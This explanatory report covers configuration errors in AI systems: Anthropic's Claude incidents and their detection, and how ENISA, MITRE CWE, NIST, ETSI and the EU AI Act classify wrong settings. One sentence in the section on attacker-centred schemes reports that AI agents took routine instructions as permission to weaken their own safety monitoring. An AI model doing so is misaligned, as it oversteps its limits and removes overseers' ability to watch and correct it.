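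The compiler fault arose from mixed numerical precision. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. Claude's software calculated the probability of each next word with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers, which the chips handle faster. A compiler option that is on by default allowed this. Different steps could then give different results for which word was most likely, and the most likely word sometimes dropped out.

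Engineers noticed the problem in December 2024 at a temperature of zero, where the model should always pick the most likely word, and added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a separate bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely words. This method returned completely wrong results with certain settings and numbers of simultaneous requests.

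Only the misconfigured servers are a clear case of erroneous configuration. The routing error is a mixed case. Anthropic corrected it by changing the routing logic, which suggests a programming mistake, but a change in how requests were distributed had made it about twenty times worse. The compiler fault was a software defect, although a default option had caused the earlier problem that led to the workaround.

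Anthropic's tests missed all three. McAllister writes that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes and that the tests were not sensitive enough. The routing error was hard to detect early on. If a model gets 80% of questions right, its score on a random set of 1,000 questions typically varies by about 1.3 percentage points by chance. Sending 0.8% of requests to the wrong server would lower that score by only 0.6 points, even if every one of those answers were wrong. At the error's peak, the score could have fallen by as much as 13 points, but only in a test that used the same routing as users' requests.

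User complaints did not point to a single cause, because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. Even so, Anthropic said in its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that detailed user reports had helped it find the bugs.

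### A default that Anthropic chose and then reversed

In 2026 a deliberate change to a setting caused similar complaints. Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long the model reasons before it answers. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much faster answers. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April and called the change "the wrong tradeoff" in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

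Anyone could have switched back to high effort, and Anthropic added notices and a more visible control to make that clear, but most people stayed on medium. This supports the case against Ray's old default, since most users kept the default even when the setting was harmless and well advertised.

Two other changes overlapped with the complaints. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. The line limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between actions to 25 words. Several weeks of testing had shown no problem. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests with and without individual lines of the prompt, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance. They removed the line on 20 April. The other change contained a programming error that made the model repeatedly lose its earlier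 reasoning.

Anthropic's two accounts describe six faults. Wrong settings clearly caused three of them (the misconfigured servers, the effort default and the extra line in the prompt) and contributed to a fourth, the routing error. Six faults at one company are far too few to estimate how common configuration errors are among AI incidents, but they show that a company can misjudge a setting it has tested, as well as introduce a wrong one by accident.

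### What would have caught these errors

An access review should have caught the Microsoft link. The company's scan flagged it, but the person or process that assessed the result wrongly dismissed it as a false alarm. Microsoft has since fixed the cause of that error. Wiz recommends keeping files for outsiders in a separate storage account, which would have protected the private data even if nobody had reviewed the link. Microsoft advises making such links valid for an hour or less, which suits a transfer between colleagues but not a public download page.

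The simplest way to check for open Ray and Ollama servers is to try connecting from outside the network without logging in. An operator can do this in minutes and repeat it after every change. Hou and colleagues ran much the same check on thousands of other people's servers.

Engineers would probably have found the misconfigured Claude servers if they had sent the same prompts to servers with the new settings and servers with the old ones, which were known to work, and compared the answers. Google's comparison run isolated the effect of its misapplied training penalty in much the same way. A simple check for Thai characters in English answers would also have helped, and Anthropic has added one. The compiler fault was harder to catch by comparison, because the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. In a comment on the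 programmers' forum Hacker News, quoted by InfoQ, Mike Hearn criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. Such tests might have caught the fault, but only if they reproduced the conditions on the live servers.

Monitoring the live system by counting the short requests that arrived at the long-context servers would have revealed the routing error without anyone having to judge the quality of the answers. Anthropic instead promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers that users reach. These tests should catch a large fault like the one on 31 August, but could still miss one that affects 0.8% of requests.

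A staged release would have best suited the change to the default effort setting. Anthropic could have moved a small, random group of users to medium effort first, then compared their complaints and results with everyone else's before changing the setting for all. The company has now promised gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for any change that might make the model less capable. However, a staged release can still miss faults. Anthropic was already trying out changes on small groups of servers or users in 2025, but this did not stop the three faults of that summer.

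## How security frameworks and EU law classify configuration errors

Anyscale and its critics disagreed about whether Ray's missing login was a vulnerability or a matter for the people who deployed it. Security frameworks also differ over how to classify configuration errors. ENISA lists them as threats, MITRE lists some as weaknesses, and other schemes treat them as failures to manage settings or as faults that someone is legally required to prevent. The label affects who looks for the error and what they do about it.

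### Can an accident be a threat?

ENISA's 2020 report cites ISO 27005, an international standard on information-security risk, for the idea that risk arises when threats "abuse vulnerabilities" of assets. ENISA's list of threats includes careless users, malfunctions and natural disasters, although "abuse" suggests intent to harm.

The standard mostly supports ENISA's view, because under its 2018 edition threats can be accidental as well as deliberate. The main difficulty with configuration errors is separating the threat from the vulnerability. Suppose an installer sets the threshold of a face-matching door lock too low. The installer's carelessness is a threat in ENISA's sense, and the low threshold is a vulnerability, since a stranger who looks like an employee can now get in. An analyst who records both may count one problem twice, but one who records only the stranger will overlook the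 installer, who may make the same mistake on the next door.

Analysts can use a list of threats to consider who might make an error and why, and a list of weaknesses to identify the flaw in the product, whoever caused it. A list of controls helps them find which check was missing, and the law determines who is accountable for the result. An organisation can use all four, but each is incomplete.

### Human error in ENISA's 2021 report

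ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) reduces the threats to six, with seven sub-threats, and no longer lists "Erroneous configuration of models". The closest match is "Human error", a sub-threat of "Failure or malfunction of ML application", which covers mistakes by anyone involved with the model that make the application fail. ENISA's example is people who use the application for unforeseen purposes because they lack documentation. The 2020 entry is similar, but ENISA now attributes the errors more to a lack of documentation than to a lack of expertise.

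Unlike the 2020 entry, the 2021 report also links the error to specific remedies. ENISA connects human error with two vulnerabilities and three controls.

| Vulnerability | Control | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Poor access rights management | Give each role only the access it needs | People who only submit inputs cannot change the model's configuration |
| Lack of documentation | Require documentation for AI projects | Users can look up the configuration and the assumptions about how people will use the model |
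| Lack of documentation | Include the application in asset management | Each asset has a known owner |

These controls do not include awareness training. ENISA recommends awareness training that covers safe configuration, but its Annex B, which matches controls to threats, links this training to other problems, such as poisoning and unreported incidents. The omission is strange, since ENISA had named lack of expertise as the main cause of configuration errors a year earlier.

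ENISA also excludes failures of the "business use case" from the parent threat, such as an algorithm that is not accurate enough for every real situation. Some limit of this kind is reasonable, because otherwise every mediocre model would be a security problem. But this limit excludes some of the cases in the 2020 entry, which was about models that do not suit their goal. If a bank uses an advertising model for loans because nobody documented its purpose, that counts as human error, but the report does not cover a loan model that simply predicts badly.

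Annex B does not apply this limit consistently. Its vulnerabilities include training a model without considering real-life conditions, which is not in the report's main table. The matching control is to ensure that the model is resilient enough for its environment. Both come very close to the use-case failures that ENISA excluded, and ENISA gives no example of how to implement the control.

Most wrong deployment settings fall outside ENISA's threat of erroneous model configuration. Microsoft's overly permissive link would count as "Data disclosure", which ENISA attributes partly to inadequate access control and handling errors. An open Ray cluster fits the taxonomy less well, because ENISA's report does not analyse threats to supporting infrastructure.

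### CWE-1434: a wrong setting as a weakness

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of mistakes that can turn into vulnerabilities. Its entry *CWE-1434*, added in September 2025, comes closer than any other in these schemes to what engineers mean by a wrong setting. It covers products that rely on a generative model whose inference parameters (the settings used when running a finished model) "produce an unacceptably high rate of erroneous or unexpected outputs". Besides temperature, the entry lists top-k, which restricts the model to the k most likely next words, and top-p, which restricts it to the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to p.

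The entry's example is a coding assistant configured with a temperature of 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 2 with a default of 1. According to MITRE, this setting makes the assistant much more likely to invent software packages. The corrected configuration uses 0.2. MITRE warns that a very low temperature can make the assistant worse at unusual problems, that nobody can work out the best value in advance, and that the assistant will still invent some packages. It therefore also suggests checking independently that each package exists and comes from a trusted source. The measurements support this check better than the lower temperature, since the study of Rust packages found no significant effect of temperature.

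For wrong settings in general, MITRE recommends testing values before use, monitoring the model's performance afterwards and documenting how to choose the settings. Testers can look for the weakness by varying the settings and comparing the outputs, which MITRE rates as moderately effective.

The definition does not specify what error rate is "unacceptably high", so the same temperature setting can be a weakness in one product and harmless in another. The same question of context arises in ENISA's 2020 entry.

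CWE-1434 also confuses inference settings with training settings. Its title and definition concern inference, but according to the longer description, these parameters affect the learning rate and can stop a model from converging during training. The learning rate is used only during training. Elsewhere the entry mentions training hyperparameters that developers choose without adequate validation, so it is unclear whether a bad learning rate belongs under CWE-1434. If the entry covers only inference settings, as its title suggests, then the poor fine-tuning settings that weakened models' refusals have no AI-specific entry in CWE.

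In 2025, MITRE noted that it knew of no clear real-world examples in CVE, the public register of individual vulnerabilities, and the note is still in the October 2026 version. MITRE suspects under-reporting, because reports tend to describe the damage rather than the setting that caused it, and outside researchers often cannot see the configuration. Hosted services may also contribute to the lack of examples. When Anthropic corrected its misconfigured servers, for example, customers had nothing to patch.

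In April 2026 MITRE gathered the AI-related entries into one view, CWE-1448. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses then on the list, and only four of them are specific to AI:

- failure to detect or handle manipulated inputs, such as altered images
- failure to check a generative model's output
- prompt injection, where a model mistakes outside text for its developer's instructions
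- insecure inference settings (CWE-1434)

The other 13 are ordinary software flaws. They include missing authorisation and excessive privileges, which describe many open AI servers better than CWE-1434 does. MITRE places CWE-1434 in its group of general weaknesses that often appear in products without AI. This looks like a mistake, because a product without a generative model has no such settings.

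MITRE says in the same view that it is still hard to separate attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible. For CWE's purposes, it does not matter whether insecure behaviour comes from design, code, configuration or data. This suits configuration errors, because an analyst can record one without showing that anyone attacked the system or meant to.

In October, MITRE announced CWE 5.0, which lets entries refer to phases of AI development (*News & Events*, 2026). CWE-1434 now lists fine-tuning as a phase in which developers can prevent the weakness, but it still lists mistakes made in training under "Build and Compilation".

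### Schemes built around attackers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used vocabulary for attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which is intended to give other standards and guides a common language. According to the OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), the main dimensions of the NIST taxonomy are the type of machine learning, the stage of the attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

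An accidental error has no attacker, so an analyst would have to leave most of these fields blank. NIST deliberately omits such errors because it presents the taxonomy as guidance on adversaries who make AI systems malfunction. This focus helps a defender find countermeasures to a known attack, but not a hospital whose model fails because someone chose the wrong threshold.

MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, includes a case study of a misconfigured server at Clearview AI. The company sells software that identifies people by searching photographs collected from the internet. In 2020 a researcher at the security firm SpiderSilk found that the server holding Clearview's code required a password but let anyone register an account. The code contained keys to the company's cloud storage, where the researcher found copies of its apps, access tokens for its internal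 chat and about 70,000 videos. According to ATLAS, an attacker could have copied training data or tampered with later versions of the software so that face recognition worked badly.

ATLAS records the wrong setting only as the intruder's point of entry, and classifies the steps that the intruder took or could have taken next. This shows how a mistake on an ordinary server can affect a model's results. But the case is in the catalogue because somebody got in, so a threshold that produced false matches for years without any intruder would not qualify.

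Even ENISA's broader list of threat actors behind such errors includes only humans, so it does not cover an AI agent that changes a setting itself. According to ABC News, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that AI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring.

### Schemes built around controls

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, is the main US catalogue of controls, which are measures that an organisation takes to reduce risk. It was last revised in August 2025. Its configuration management (CM) family applies to any computer system. CM-2 requires a documented baseline configuration, CM-4 requires an analysis of each change before it takes effect, and CM-6 requires documented settings.

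CM-6 can cover a model's settings even though NIST wrote it with ordinary computers in mind. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-6* includes in its definition any adjustable parameter that affects a system's security, privacy or functionality, and a decision threshold clearly affects functionality. However, its examples are settings such as file permissions and network ports, and CM-6's main rule suits those better. The rule requires the most restrictive setting that still lets the organisation do its work, so an unused network port should be closed. The right threshold for a face search is less obvious, because the strictest one also misses the largest number of wanted people.

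NIST is now adapting the catalogue to AI through overlays, which are sets of adjustments for a particular kind of system. In a draft outline for predictive models, NIST (2026) warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour and introduce bias or reduce accuracy. The draft extends the CM-2 baseline to model configuration, and the CM-4 analysis to data pipelines, software libraries and the model's behaviour. It also applies least privilege to AI agents, so NIST at least recognises that software can misuse its access.

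The warning about minor changes describes accidents well, but the outline ties every control to an attack in NIST's taxonomy. It ties CM-4 to evasion, in which somebody alters an input to fool the model. A reader who searched the overlay by attack would find CM-4 only under evasion, although its text applies equally to an engineer's mistake.

The overlays are far from finished. The outline lists CM-6, the control that best fits wrong settings, only as a possible addition and does not adapt it. NIST had planned to publish the first full drafts by the end of June 2026, but on 20 October its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as the latest draft. (The name changed because an executive order told US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".) NIST says organisations will be free to adopt as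 many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

Europe already has a finished standard. ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw conflicting standards. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Three of its provisions deal directly with configuration:

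- Developers and operators shall assess the security risks of any new or changed setting, at any stage of the system's life.
- Developers should keep a log of changes to system prompts and other model configuration.
- Operators shall give users guidance on configuring the system, on its appropriate use and on the ways it might fail.

The log is only recommended, although it would help engineers trace a fault such as the drop in quality after Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt. The required assessment covers only security risks, and a developer could reasonably argue that slightly worse programming answers are not a security matter.

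Both CM-4 and ETSI's risk assessment depend on somebody changing a setting. Neither prompts a review when an operator installs a system and leaves the default threshold in place, or when a force starts using an existing system for a new kind of search. CM-6 covers the settings themselves, so it can catch the untouched default if the person who documents them knows enough to question the value.

### The EU AI Act

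The EU's AI Act of 2024 has no category for configuration errors. It assigns duties to *providers*, who develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name, and *deployers*, who use them professionally. The relevant articles apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those for credit scoring and for identifying people remotely by their faces. Unlocking a phone by face is not included, because it only confirms that a person is who they claim to be.

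Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, separates accidents from attacks more clearly than ENISA does. One paragraph requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with the system. The next covers outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities. A provider therefore cannot dismiss a foreseeable operating mistake just because nobody attacked the system.

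Article 13 requires the provider's instructions for use to state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, and any foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people. If such a rule had applied to the British police software, officers might have learned of its bias much earlier. The article does not mention thresholds, but a provider can hardly state the accuracy of a face-matching system without saying which threshold it used.

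Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions, monitor the system and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. ENISA blamed a similar problem, lack of expertise, in 2020, but the Act makes deployers legally responsible for addressing it.

The AI Act's definition of intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use, so it also covers the mismatch between goal and model that ENISA describes. Under Article 25, a bank that used an advertising model for loans would become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties, including those on accuracy and documentation.

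Under the 2024 text, these duties apply to face identification and credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for these uses to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so deployers cannot tell from the original date alone whether they have to comply today.

### One threshold under each scheme

A police force in an EU country could buy face-search software and leave the threshold at a default meant for sorting everyday photographs, like the 80% default in the ACLU's test of Rekognition. Officers would then receive many false matches without any attack on the system.

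CWE-1434 does not apply, because face matching is not generative AI. An older entry, CWE-1188, covers insecure defaults that a vendor expects administrators to change, and it might fit if the false matches affect security. Under the AI Act, the police force is probably at fault if it ignored instructions to use a higher threshold, but the provider bears more responsibility if its instructions did not cover the threshold.

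| Scheme | Classification | What an investigator would check |
|---|---|---|
| ENISA's 2020 taxonomy | Threat: erroneous configuration of models | Whether staff understood the model and its context |
| ENISA's 2021 report | Threat: human error, if the application fails as a result | Documentation and access rights |
| MITRE's CWE | Weakness: possibly CWE-1188, not CWE-1434 | The vendor's choice of default |
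| NIST's attack taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS | No entry without an attacker | Whether anyone exploited the threshold |
| NIST's SP 800-53 | Failed control: CM-6 | Whether anyone documented and approved the value |
| ETSI's EN 304 223 | Failed requirement, if the guidance on configuration was inadequate | What guidance the users received |
| EU AI Act | Possible breach by the provider (Articles 13 and 15) or the deployer (Article 26) | What the instructions required and what the force did |
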